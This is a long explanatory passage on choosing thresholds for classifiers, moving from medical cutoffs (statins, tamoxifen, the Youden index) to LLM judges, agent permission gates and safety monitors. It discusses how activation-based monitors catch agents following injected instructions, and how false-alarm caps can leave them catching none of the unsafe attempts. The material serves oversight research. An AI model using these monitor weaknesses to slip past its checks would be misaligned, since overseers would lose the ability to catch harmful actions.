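| 1% | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.1% |

W. J. Youden, who proposed the index in 1950, wrote that it "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this is true only at a base rate of 50%. Lung cancer is more common in men than in women, so a doctor who relied on the index would treat a missed cancer as less serious in a man than in a woman. Smits doubts that any oncologist thinks this way.

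Smits does see a use for the index in health systems. Many false alarms are tolerable when a disease is rare, because a positive screening test usually just sends someone to a doctor, but doctors want fewer false alarms when the disease is common and a positive result may lead to an invasive procedure. Smits objects only to using the index by default, as some researchers still do. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (2025) recommends the index for evaluating any diagnostic test, while accepting that deciding which error matters more is a clinical question.

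In AI evaluation, a failure's rarity has no such link to its consequences. If 1% of an agent's actions leak a password and 1% leave a badly formatted file, the index implies that missing either one is as bad as 99 false alarms.

A developer can end up with that ratio without using the index. On a test set that is half harmful, accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of acceptable cases that pass, so the most accurate cutoff also has the highest Youden index. Suppose the developer keeps that cutoff in deployment, where 1% of cases are harmful. If the cases otherwise resemble the test set, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same, so the cutoff still maximises the index, but the implied cost ratio rises from 1 to 99.

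Choosing the threshold that maximises F1, which combines precision and the hit rate, makes the implied cost ratio R depend on how good the evaluator is. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of hits, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The denominator is the number of flagged cases plus the number of harmful ones. Flagging one more case with probability p of being harmful adds, on average, 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. With calibrated scores, the best threshold is therefore half of the highest F1 the evaluator can reach. If that is 0.5, the threshold is 25% and R is 3. If a better evaluator reaches 0.8, the threshold is 40% and R falls to 1.5, as if misses had become less harmful. Washton and Toma penalised a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm in training, then tuned one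 model's threshold by maximising F1, which need not preserve that ratio.

### What machine-learning researchers report

Flores and colleagues surveyed how often papers report these metrics. Among papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, reported accuracy, as did 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported the AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy.

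Few papers used a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. It also averages performance over a range of cost ratios. Brier scores, counted together with mean squared error, appeared in fewer than 15% of papers at each conference, and log loss, another proper rule, appeared in fewer than 5%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers had a second language model check them and read only a handful of papers themselves. Still, the gap in use between accuracy and proper scoring rules is too large for a few misread papers to explain.

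The AUC, which the health researchers prefer, doesn't require choosing a single cutoff, but it still involves assumptions about costs. Flores and colleagues build on a result by the statistician David Hand. For a calibrated model, the AUC amounts to an average of the expected loss over many thresholds, with more weight on thresholds equal to scores the model gives often. The distribution of the model's scores therefore determines how much each cost ratio counts, even though nobody trained the model to judge costs.

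Ranking metrics are appropriate when people can act on only a fixed number of cases. If a safety team can read 50 transcripts a day, it should read the 50 most suspicious ones, and their exact probabilities don't affect the choice. An autonomy gate has no such quota and has to judge each action separately.

### Round numbers as targets

Once a field treats a round number as the mark of a good model, researchers have a reason to reach it. White and colleagues searched more than 19 million abstracts and found AUC values in 96,986 of them. They sorted the values into bins 0.01 wide, fitted a smooth curve to the counts, and looked for departures from it. Thousands of values didn't fit the curve, and there were too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Ordinary rounding doesn't explain the pattern, because they excluded values given to only one decimal place.

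White and colleagues conclude that authors are at least partly responsible for the pile-ups. Journals could have caused them by rejecting papers with lower scores, so the team looked separately at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results, and found a similar pattern. This evidence is indirect, because they saw only the published values, not the analyses that authors had discarded.

Researchers can raise an AUC by trying hundreds of combinations of predictors, removing patients who are hard to classify, picking a favourable random seed, or rounding 0.79 up to 0.8. Such models then perform worse than reported when other researchers test them on new patients. Similar research found an unusual number of reported values at 0.7 for Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items in a questionnaire assess the same thing.

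The developer of an LLM judge has even more freedom. Rewording the prompt, changing the grading scale or leaving out ties takes minutes, and each change gives another chance to pass a benchmark's minimum. A histogram of published agreement rates would show whether they cluster just above 80%. Benchmark organisers can make this kind of tuning harder by keeping the final test cases secret and asking entrants how many versions they tried.

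### How the threshold for statins moved

Statins lower cholesterol and so reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. For people who have had neither, US guidelines base the decision to prescribe statins largely on the estimated risk of cardiovascular disease over the next 10 years. In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered their threshold to 7.5%. The US Preventive Services Task Force later chose 10%. The MDedge commentary *Did Statin Decision Making Just Get Harder* called these thresholds "arbitrary and derived only by opinion".

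In 2026, the two heart associations and other societies issued a new guideline that changed both the thresholds and the risk calculator. The new calculator, PREVENT, gives risk estimates about 40–50% lower than the old one's. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) uses national health survey data to separate the effects of the two changes. Switching calculators but keeping the 7.5% cutoff would have removed 10.4 million adults from the group who take a statin or should be offered one. Lowering the cutoff to 5% brought back 7.4 million of them.

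This complicates the claim that the threshold isn't part of the model. A threshold derived from harms and benefits depends on the decision, so it should be the same for every calibrated model. But if the old calculator overestimated risk, the true risk of patients it scored at 7.5% was lower, and the cutoff made sense only with that calculator. A developer who replaces one LLM judge with another and keeps the cutoff at 0.7 can make the same mistake. The new judge may rank cases better and still flag far too few, because it gives the same cases lower scores.

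Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026) reproduces the reasoning behind the new guideline's lowest threshold, 3%. In trials, a moderate dose of a statin cut cardiovascular events by 35% and caused one extra case of diabetes for every 100 people treated over 10 years. Treating 100 people whose risk of an event is r prevents 100 × 0.35 × r events. When r is 2.9%, treatment prevents one event for each extra case of diabetes, and the guideline rounds this to 3%. A high dose cuts events by 45% but causes one extra case of diabetes for every 33 people, so its threshold is about 7%.

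The calculation counts a heart attack or stroke as no worse than a diabetes diagnosis. If a heart attack or stroke were counted as twice as bad, the threshold for the moderate dose would be 1.4%. Another reason given in the guideline, unrelated to harms, is that about as many adults reach 3% on the new calculator as reached 5% on the old one.

Other analyses give much higher thresholds. *Statins for primary prevention of cardiovascular events in people with HIV* (2025) weighed prevented disease against harmful outcomes and arrived at a threshold of 13.8% over 10 years. That study covers a particular group of patients, but Wynants and colleagues had noted in 2019 that detailed analyses of harms and benefits favoured higher thresholds than those in use. Calculating a threshold doesn't settle such disputes, but it lets critics identify the input that seems wrong, which they can't do with a cutoff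 based only on opinion.

Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, set out the current rules. Doctors recommend a statin at a 10-year risk of 5% or more and consider one, after discussing it with the patient, at 3% to just under 5%. Below 3% they mainly advise on lifestyle, but a statin is reasonable for people aged 30–59 who have high cholesterol or a 30-year risk of at least 10%.

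That last provision affects more people than the lower cutoffs do. Diao and colleagues estimate that the wider criteria for considering a statin add 20.8 million adults, mostly because of the 30-year risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a different estimate, nearly 25 million. The choice of which outcome to predict can matter more than the choice of threshold. An evaluator's owner makes the same choice when deciding whether "harmful" covers only the damage a command does immediately or also what it makes possible later in the session.

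### The case for a simple cutoff

Doctors have little time, and a single cutoff is easy to remember, teach and audit. Wynants and colleagues accept that risk groups tied to a recommended action help in emergency medicine, where nobody has time to deliberate. A default cutoff also protects patients whose doctor would otherwise guess.

Simple cutoffs can be hard to get rid of, though. Several trials of drugs that reduce the risk of breast cancer, such as tamoxifen, defined high risk as a 1.66% chance of developing the disease within five years. This is the risk of a 60-year-old woman, according to an editorial quoted in AJMC's *USPSTF Recommends Risk-Reducing Medication Use in Women at Increased Risk*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved tamoxifen and raloxifene for women with a risk of at least 1.67%, nearly the same cutoff.

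Tamoxifen also causes harm. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Medication Use to Reduce Risk of Breast Cancer* (2019) estimates that giving it to 1,000 women for five years prevents 7 invasive breast cancers but causes 5 blood clots and 4 cancers of the womb lining. As *Risk determination and prevention of breast cancer* recounts, the Task Force suggested in 2013 that 3% might be a better threshold once doctors took the drugs' toxicity into account. In 2019 it said that no single cutoff suits all women, but that those whose risk is 3% or higher are likely to benefit more than they are harmed.

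The FDA still uses 1.67% as its cutoff for high breast cancer risk. *Breast cancer risk level and prediction of tumor aggressiveness* (2026) found that 31% of women in a US screening network were above that cutoff and 6% were above 3%. A quarter of the women would therefore count as high-risk under the 1.67% cutoff but not under a 3% cutoff.

A simple rule doesn't guarantee that people will follow it, either. *Elevated risk thresholds predict endocrine risk-reducing medication use* covered 104,223 women in the same network. Of those at or above the 1.67% cutoff, 2.3% were taking a preventive drug, compared with about 0.6% of the others. Some of that difference must reflect the risk itself, since a woman with a strong family history has reason to consider the drug regardless of the cutoff. Cholesterol targets are also simple numbers, yet the American College of Cardiology reports that of the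 39 million adults taking cholesterol-lowering drugs on the strongest grade of recommendation, 79% are above their target.

A software gate can apply a threshold of 0.99% as reliably as one of 50%, so ease of use is no reason to prefer the rounder number. The developers who configure the gate still need a default, because many will never estimate a cost ratio and will keep whatever setting they receive. A supplier should therefore derive the default from stated costs and make it easy to change.

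### Applying the lessons to evaluators

Accuracy, F1 and the Youden index are calculated the same way for tumours and shell commands. Wynants and colleagues propose reporting results over a range of plausible thresholds, which would work for both. To find the range, they suggest asking people for the most false positives they would accept to find one true case. An answer of 16 gives a threshold of about 6%, and a more cautious person might choose 1%. A benchmark's organisers can't know how much harm errors will do to each user of an evaluator, but they can publish its hit rate and false-alarm rate at many cutoffs so that users can look up the rates at the cutoff they need.

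The upper end of the range transfers less well to AI evaluators. Wynants and colleagues seldom go above 50%, because missing a serious illness is usually worse than a false alarm. For an evaluator that checks a draft for minor style errors, a false alarm may be worse than a missed error. If each wrong rejection makes an agent repeat an hour of work, the threshold should be well above 50%.

Whether a probability is more useful than a risk group depends on who receives the result. Telling a patient that the risk of cancer is 30% is more informative than calling it "low", and Wynants and colleagues give the example of couples with fertility problems, who can use an estimated chance of pregnancy to make their own plans. A gate that must allow or block a command within seconds is closer to emergency triage, where there is little time to weigh a probability. The people deciding whether to release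 a model have time to deliberate, so a report that gives them only "pass" or "fail" leaves out information they could use.

Medicine also has better evidence about consequences than AI developers do. The 3% threshold for statins relies on randomised trials that counted both the heart attacks prevented and the cases of diabetes caused. A developer rarely has comparable figures for the harm done when a gate lets a bad command through. LLM judges also change faster than risk calculators. The 7.5% cutoff for statins was used with the same calculator for 13 years, whereas a company may replace its judge several times a year and must check what the scores mean each time.

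A patient deciding whether to take tamoxifen bears both the risk of cancer and the side effects, which is a good reason to let her choose her own threshold. The user of an AI agent bears the interruptions, but a missed harmful action may damage someone else's data or money. A user annoyed by the prompts has an incentive to raise the threshold, and the people who would be harmed by missed actions have no say in it.

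## The case for agreement standards and fixed error rates

An expected-cost threshold depends on a cost ratio, and a developer can choose that ratio after seeing the results. If a permission gate misses many dangerous commands, the developer can then decide that a miss is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which may make the existing threshold look right. An outsider who thinks the ratio should be 200 has no measurement to support that figure.

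Agreement standards and fixed error rates make this harder. A developer can announce in advance that a judge must agree with people as well as people agree with one another, or that a gate must block no more than 1% of safe commands. Anyone with labelled cases can then check whether the evaluator meets that requirement, and two companies that disagree about how harmful a miss is can still compare their evaluators on the same scale.

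### Agreeing with people as well as people agree with each other

Many tasks given to LLM judges, such as deciding whether a summary is coherent or a reply is supportive, have no answer key. Human judgments are the only standard, and people disagree. A fixed minimum of 80% agreement is too strict for a task on which two careful people agree 66% of the time, and too lenient for one on which they agree 95% of the time. Comparing the judge with individual people takes the difficulty of the task into account.

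Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a pass-or-fail procedure:

1. At least three people label a sample of cases, usually 50 to 100, and so does the judge.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, case by case, how well the judge's label matches the labels of the remaining people. The researcher does the same for the person set aside.
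3. The researcher counts the share of cases on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does (ρ_judge), and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge does (ρ_person). Ties count towards both.
4. The judge beats that person if ρ_judge is greater than ρ_person − ε by a statistically significant margin, after a correction for testing several people.
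5. The researcher repeats this for each person. A judge that beats at least half of them passes.

The allowance ε (epsilon) exists because a judge is cheaper than a person and so may be worth using even if it is slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are trained annotators and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. Suppose the judge does at least as well as one person on 75% of cases, and that person does at least as well as the judge on 90%. The gap is 15 percentage points, so given enough cases, the judge counts as beating this person if the allowance is 0.2 but not if it is 0.1.

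The test can be stricter than a simple agreement rate. One of its ten datasets came from the study by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 had agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on that dataset, including GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, and none passed. On each of the other nine datasets, at least one model passed with some style of prompt.

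This test accounts for costs through ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset at values above 0.3, and nearly every model failed at values below 0.05. Between those values, the choice of ε often determines whether a model passes. They accept any value that a researcher can justify, and list the cost of annotation mistakes as one possible justification. A researcher who chooses ε after seeing the results has some of the same freedom as one who chooses R. Fixing ε in advance removes that freedom, but because ε is a single number, it still can't weight a miss more heavily than a false alarm.

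The original test needs the same people to label every case, which crowdsourced datasets rarely offer. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its test draws three human labels for each case and measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but handles several annotators. It then replaces one of the three labels with the judge's and measures agreement again. The test repeats this on many resampled sets of cases and passes the judge if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions. For example, if agreement among people is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement must stay above 0.56 when the judge's label is included.

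Omar and colleagues tried 18 recent models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed as substitutes for human annotators in 71 of 201 judge–dataset pairs, or 35%. The count rises to 95, still less than half, if each judge uses its best prompting method, but choosing the method after seeing the results is likely to inflate the count. The outcome depended heavily on the task, as every judge passed at labelling opinions in restaurant reviews and none passed on a dataset about persuasion.

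The best evidence that such a test tracks accuracy comes from a set of photographs with known correct labels, which people label correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. In simulations with 200 cases, 98% of the judges that made fewer errors than the simulated people passed, compared with fewer than 5% of those that made more.

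The test can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with people, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for security because the paid testers in Anthropic's study missed more than 86% of the dangerous commands, and a classifier that matched them perfectly would have missed the same ones. The test also becomes uninformative when people barely agree. A judge that answers at random can pass once human agreement falls below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2.

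A model can also agree with annotators overall while disagreeing with some groups of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when labels came from all annotators. Only one passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

### Two judges with the same agreement rate

Even if people's labels are always correct, the judge that agrees with them most often can be the wrong choice. Suppose several judges check the same 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are harmful. In the cost column, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 20.

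| Judge | Misses | False alarms | Agreement with the truth | Kappa | Cost at R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 90% | 0.12 | 860 |
| B | 5 | 95 | 90% | 0.43 | 195 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 97% | 0.65 | 410 |
| Flags nothing | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 1,000 |

A and B each make 100 errors, so they agree with the truth equally often, but A's errors cost more than four times as much as B's. The judge that flags nothing agrees with the truth more often than either, but it has the highest cost.

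A defender of agreement standards would reply that nobody should use raw agreement when harmful cases are rare. Kappa ranks B well above A and gives the judge that flags nothing a score of zero. But it also ranks C above B, even though C's 20 misses make its cost more than twice B's. If R were 2, C would be the right choice, with a cost of 50 against B's 105. Neither agreement nor kappa changes with R, so ranking by either one can't put the best judge first at both values of R.

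The Alternative Annotator Test has the same problem. One version of it uses a single trusted expert's labels as the reference. With yes-or-no labels, the gap between ρ_person and ρ_judge in that version is the difference in accuracy, because cases that both get right or both get wrong count equally for each. Compared with a person who never made a mistake, the judge that flags nothing would have a gap of 5 points, and A and B would each have a gap of 10. Given enough cases, all three would pass at the recommended allowance for experts.

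Calderon and colleagues found this weakness themselves. In one of their datasets, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, so a judge that always gave the top score would have passed. They correct for this by weighting each case by the inverse of its label's frequency, so that harmful and acceptable cases count equally overall. In the example, this gives B a weighted accuracy of 90%, C 79%, A 57% and the judge that flags nothing 50%. At an allowance of 0.2, only B can pass against a person who makes no mistakes.

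The reweighted test ranks the judges by cost, but only because of the numbers in the example. When 5% of cases are harmful, equal weighting makes each miss count 19 times as much as a false alarm, which is close to the assumed R of 20. As with the Youden index, this weight depends on the base rate rather than on the damage a miss does.

Agreement with people is a better guide when the two kinds of error are about equally harmful. When a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers for a league table, wrongly preferring the first answer is no worse than wrongly preferring the second. R is close to 1, and a judge that agrees with people more often is a better judge. Problems arise when a team uses a judge that qualified on agreement to screen for rare, serious failures.

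### Capping one kind of error

A developer who can't put a price on errors can limit one kind and make the other as rare as possible. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, borrowed from hypothesis testing. With α as the false-alarm budget, the rule is

maximise the hit rate, subject to false-alarm rate ≤ α

The best threshold is the lowest one that keeps the false alarm rate within a chosen limit, α. *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021) gives 5% as a typical value for α. It says the approach entered classification only in this century, though *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) traces the idea in statistics back to 1950.

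*Imbalanced classification* (2020) compares fixing an error rate with two other aims, minimising the total number of errors and minimising their weighted cost. Only the last requires a cost ratio. According to *Tightening Control*, this requirement is a serious obstacle in medicine, because a wrong diagnosis can cause anxiety and pain that are hard to price exactly. Some evaluator errors are also hard to price. The minutes lost to a blocked command can be measured, but the harm done by a reply that encourages a user's delusion is much harder to quantify.

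A cap on false alarms is also easier to check than an expected cost. The developer needs only safe cases, which are plentiful, and doesn't have to know how rare harmful ones are. A cap on misses protects the people whom a harmful action would hurt, but it doesn't limit false alarms, and checking it requires many harmful cases.

A cap on the false-positive rate can also favour the wrong evaluator. Judge A flags 60 of the 950 acceptable outputs (6.3%), and judge B flags 95 (10%). Under a 7% cap, a team that had to use the judges as configured would choose A, which catches only 10 of the 50 harmful outputs, over B, which catches 45. If B produces scores, its owner could raise the threshold until B met the cap, and B might still catch far more harmful outputs than A.

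### What a guaranteed error rate covers

An evaluator that raises false alarms on 5% of a test sample might raise them on 7% of future cases, because chance affects which cases end up in the sample. Several methods from 2026 leave a safety margin for this, but their guarantees differ.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studies monitors that use an AI model's internal activations to predict, for instance, whether an agent is about to follow an attacker's instructions. The method collects scores from safe tasks and sets the threshold at one of the highest, so only tasks scoring above it raise an alarm. This guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate on new safe tasks will stay within the chosen limit.

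Even the most cautious threshold, the highest score in the sample, requires a minimum number of tasks. It is too low only if every sampled task scored below the level that 5% of safe tasks exceed. For m independent tasks, the probability of this is 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. A 10% budget requires 29 safe tasks and a 1% budget requires 299. In one of the four settings, Gao had only 23 independent safe units, too few for a 5% or 10% budget, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao counted this as a failure to find a threshold rather than as a false-alarm rate of zero.

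The guarantee doesn't cover the detection rate. In a test with attackers' instructions hidden in tool results, one monitor had an AUC of 0.92 for individual attempts by the agent. At the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent made an unsafe attempt. The AUC was still high because it averages the detection rate over every possible false-alarm rate, while the budget allows only the lowest ones.

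A false-alarm budget also has to be defined per check or per task. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe task is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, with ten checks and 64% with 20. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a 5% false-alarm rate for a monitor that interrupts most long tasks. Gao avoids this problem by applying the budget to whole tasks.

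Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used one model to repeatedly score the safety of text while another model writes it. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The user can cap either false alarms or misses, and can choose between two strengths of guarantee. The cap applies to the complete output, so it already accounts for the number of checks.

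The weaker guarantee holds on average. If many developers each calibrated a monitor on their own sample, their average false-alarm rate would be within the cap, but some monitors would exceed it. With k false alarms on n safe examples, the rule requires

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ cap

Under the weaker guarantee, a threshold set with 100 safe examples and a 5% cap may produce up to four false alarms in the sample. The stronger guarantee limits the share of developers whose monitors exceed the cap, so each developer needs a larger margin. Gao's method provides the stronger guarantee and allows only one false alarm in a sample of 100. A company that will calibrate a single gate and use it for a year should want the stronger guarantee, because it has no other gates to offset the effect of an unlucky sample.

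Neither guarantee improves the underlying scores. Schirmer and colleagues tested two monitors on maths problems, and both could meet a false-alarm cap of about 30%. Under that cap, a dedicated checking model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while a monitor based on the writing model's own confidence caught only about half. When the researchers capped misses at a low rate instead, the false-alarm rate was correspondingly high.

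If a judge is allowed to abstain, its error rate on the verdicts it does give can be capped. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had judges decide whether answers to factual questions were correct. A judge that is unsure searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure it abstains. The method chooses an uncertainty threshold for each stage so that, with 95% confidence, the error rate on the verdicts given stays below the cap. The average error rate was at or below the cap in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset.

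With a 5% cap, no judge gave a verdict on more than 21% of the questions in any dataset, and many gave almost none. With a 20% cap, web search raised the share of questions one judge answered in a dataset from 7% to 82%. The 95% confidence applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Searching through many pairs for the one that lets a judge answer the most questions requires a further correction, which Badshah and colleagues report separately.

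Their cap treats both kinds of wrong verdict alike, so it has the same flaw as an agreement rate. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the judge that flags nothing is wrong on 5% of them, so it would satisfy a 10% cap without ever abstaining, even though it misses every harmful output.

Separate caps avoid this. In *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from the MAPIE software library, a judge looks for made-up answers. At least 80% of its "made-up" verdicts and 85% of its "not made-up" verdicts must be right, and it may abstain on no more than 20% of cases. The procedure sets the judge to abstain for scores between 0.4 and 0.5. On new cases, 87% of the "made-up" verdicts and 93% of the "not made-up" verdicts are right, and the judge abstains on 8%.

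The scores in that example are simulated, and half the answers are made up. The judge flags 87.5% of the made-up answers and 12.5% of the correct ones. If only 5% of answers were made up, only 27% of the answers it flagged would be made up. A cap on the share of flags that are wrong therefore holds only at the base rate of the calibration sample, while a cap on the false-alarm rate can still hold if the base rate changes, as long as the safe cases stay the same.

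| Method | What stays under the cap | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | Share of safe tasks that set off an alarm | 95% confidence |
| Schirmer and colleagues, weaker form | Share of safe outputs flagged at any point, or of harmful outputs never flagged | On average over calibration samples |
| Schirmer and colleagues, stronger form | The same | Holds for all but a chosen fraction of calibration samples |
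| Badshah and colleagues | Share of the verdicts given that are wrong | 95% confidence for thresholds fixed in advance |
| MAPIE | Share of wrong verdicts of each kind, and share of abstentions | 90% confidence in the example |

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration sample. Some of Gao's thresholds, set to limit false alarms to 10%, produced rates of 19–20% on new tasks.

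Guaranteeing that a monitor stays within its false-alarm budget also means catching fewer of the cases it is looking for. *Tightening Control* points out that when data are limited, a classifier can't both converge on the best one within the budget and be certain to stay within it. The best one typically uses the whole budget, so a small error in estimating it can lead to exceeding the budget. A developer who wants certainty has to aim for a lower false-alarm rate. When Gao's monitor looked for high-stakes user requests, the threshold for a 5% budget produced false alarms on only 0.7% of the other requests and caught 64% of the high-stakes ones. The threshold for a 10% budget produced 2.3% false alarms and caught 74%.

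### The cost ratio behind a cap

A cap and a cost ratio are two ways of choosing a point on the same ROC curve. To see which cost ratio a cap implies, suppose the owner lowers the threshold slightly, which raises the hit rate by ΔH and the false-alarm rate by ΔF. If P is the base rate, then for every case the evaluator sees there are P·ΔH more hits, each worth R, and (1 − P)·ΔF more false alarms, each costing 1. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

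P·ΔH·R > (1 − P)·ΔF

The owner should stop when the two sides are equal. At that point the slope of the curve, ΔH/ΔF, is

slope = (1 − P)/(P × R)

Rousson and Zumbrunn gave this condition for medical tests, with 1/R in place of t/(1 − t). In machine learning, it goes back to *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, in which Provost and Fawcett drew straight lines across the ROC graph to connect points with equal expected cost. The base rate and the error costs determine the slope of the lines, and the best threshold is where the ROC curve touches the line nearest the top left corner. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) explains that the slope matters because, at any threshold, the curve's slope equals how many times more common that score is among harmful cases than among acceptable ones.

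The formula also works in reverse. Someone who picks a point on the curve for any other reason has acted as if

R = (1 − P)/(P × slope)

The table uses an invented evaluator whose hit rate is the tenth root of its false-alarm rate, which gives an AUC of 0.91. The last two columns show the cost ratio that each cap implies at two base rates.

| Cap on false alarms | Hit rate | Slope | Implied R if 5% of cases are harmful | Implied R if 0.5% are harmful |
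|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 6.3 | 3 | 32 |
| 5% | 74% | 1.5 | 13 | 134 |
| 10% | 79% | 0.79 | 24 | 251 |

When 5% of cases are harmful, a developer who adopts the usual 1% cap on false alarms is treating a miss as only three times as bad as a false alarm. If harmful cases were ten times rarer, the implied ratio would be about ten times higher, even though each one does the same damage. The ratio also depends on the evaluator's quality. A better evaluator, whose hit rate is the twentieth root of its false-alarm rate, would catch 79% of harmful cases at the 1% cap and raise the implied ratio from 3 to nearly 5.

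In Gao's results, moving from the 5% to the 10% budget added about 10 percentage points to the hit rate and 1.7 points to the false-alarm rate, a slope of 6. If 1% of requests were high-stakes, an operator who stayed with the 5% budget would be treating a miss as less than 17 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who thinks a miss is worse than that should object to the 5% budget.

ROC curves drawn from real data are not smooth, which complicates the calculation. *The VOROS* (2024) shows that the best points lie on the curve's upper hull, the outline a string would make if stretched over the top of the curve. A corner of the hull is the best choice for a range of cost ratios, so a cap that leads there implies that range rather than a single ratio. A point below the hull isn't the best choice for any cost ratio, so a developer whose cap leads there could do better with another threshold.

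### When a cap is still the right choice

A cap can be reasonable even though it implies a cost ratio, because people who can't agree on R may still agree on a cap. Suppose a company, its customers and a regulator have to choose a threshold for the evaluator in the table, and 5% of cases are harmful. If their estimates of R run from 3 to 24, their preferred caps run from 1% to 10%. They can settle on a 5% cap without any of them conceding that R is 13. Afterwards they can check whether the company kept to the cap by counting false alarms, without arguing about harm again.

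A cap protects against convenient choices only if the developer sets it before seeing the results, because a developer who has seen the ROC curve can pick a convenient cap as easily as a convenient R. The developer also has to announce beforehand what counts as one case, how it will choose the calibration sample and which kind of guarantee applies, since changing any of these can turn a failure into a pass.

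The parties can use the formula to check such an agreement. Suppose 5% of cases are harmful and everyone involved thinks a miss is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm. A 1% cap must then be too strict for this evaluator, because it implies an R of 3. The parties can rule it out without agreeing on the exact value of R. They should repeat the check whenever the base rate changes or the developer replaces the evaluator.

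A shortage of reviewers can justify a cap on the false-alarm rate even when everyone agrees on the costs. Suppose an agent platform handles 10,000 actions a day, of which 50 are harmful, and sends every flagged action to a person. If R is 250, the evaluator in the table should run at a false-alarm rate of 10%, which produces about 1,035 flags a day. If the reviewers can handle only 130, most flags will wait in a queue, and reviewers will get to the harmful actions among them too late. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the evaluator produces 131 flags, including 32 harmful actions, and reviewers can read nearly all of them in time.

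*Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) handles such cases by combining the lines of equal cost with a limit on how many items the classifier may assign to each class. Expected costs still determine the threshold, but only within that limit. Limiting the number of flags is better than limiting the false-alarm rate, because reviewers also spend time on true alarms.

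Limited capacity doesn't always favour the evaluator with fewer flags. If reviewers can read only 70 of the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example, they can read all 70 of judge A's flags and find 10 harmful outputs. If they instead read a random half of judge B's 140 flags, they can expect to find 22 or 23. If B ranks its flags by suspicion, they should find more by reading the top 70.

Comparing the capped threshold with the unconstrained one also shows the value of adding reviewers. On the agent platform, moving from 1% to 10% false alarms would catch about 8 more harmful actions a day and require about 900 more reviews. At an R of 250, catching those 8 actions is worth about 2,000 false alarms, more than twice the number added. The 1% cap is right for the platform's current staff, but the platform should hire more reviewers.

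## Can anyone state what the errors cost?

The case for hiring more reviewers depended on everyone agreeing that a miss was 250 times as bad as a false alarm. Often nobody knows the ratio, so a critic could fairly call R a guess that looks like a measurement. The harm from a leaked password depends on who finds it, which a developer can only guess when setting the threshold. People also weigh the same errors differently, because one customer hates interruptions and another has irreplaceable data. Some of the harm falls on outsiders, such as a stranger whose address an agent posts online, and their losses never appear in the developer's accounts.

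Doctors also find it hard to say what errors cost. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) reply, in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, that nobody can use a risk model without a threshold. If a model puts a man's risk of aggressive prostate cancer at 40%, it doesn't help anyone decide on a biopsy unless someone can say whether 40% is high enough. Clinical researchers have therefore looked for ways to find a threshold without assigning a cost to each error.

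### Asking for the threshold directly

Almost nobody would do a biopsy at a 1% risk of cancer, and almost everybody would at 99%. Vickers and colleagues suggest starting from these extremes and moving inwards until the doctor is no longer sure whether to do the biopsy.

Another is to ask, as Wynants and colleagues suggested, how many false positives someone would accept to find one true case. Vickers and colleagues count all the biopsies instead, so an answer of 10 means nine unnecessary ones and a threshold of 10%. The wording matters most when the numbers are small. "Two biopsies to find one cancer" gives a threshold of 50%, but "two unnecessary biopsies" gives 33%.

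The owner of an autonomy gate could ask customers how many harmless commands the gate may block to stop one that leaks a password. An answer of 200 gives a threshold of 0.5%, without anyone having to estimate the dollar cost of a leak. Such answers are probably less reliable for very rare or severe harms, since few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1,000 and 10,000 blocked commands.

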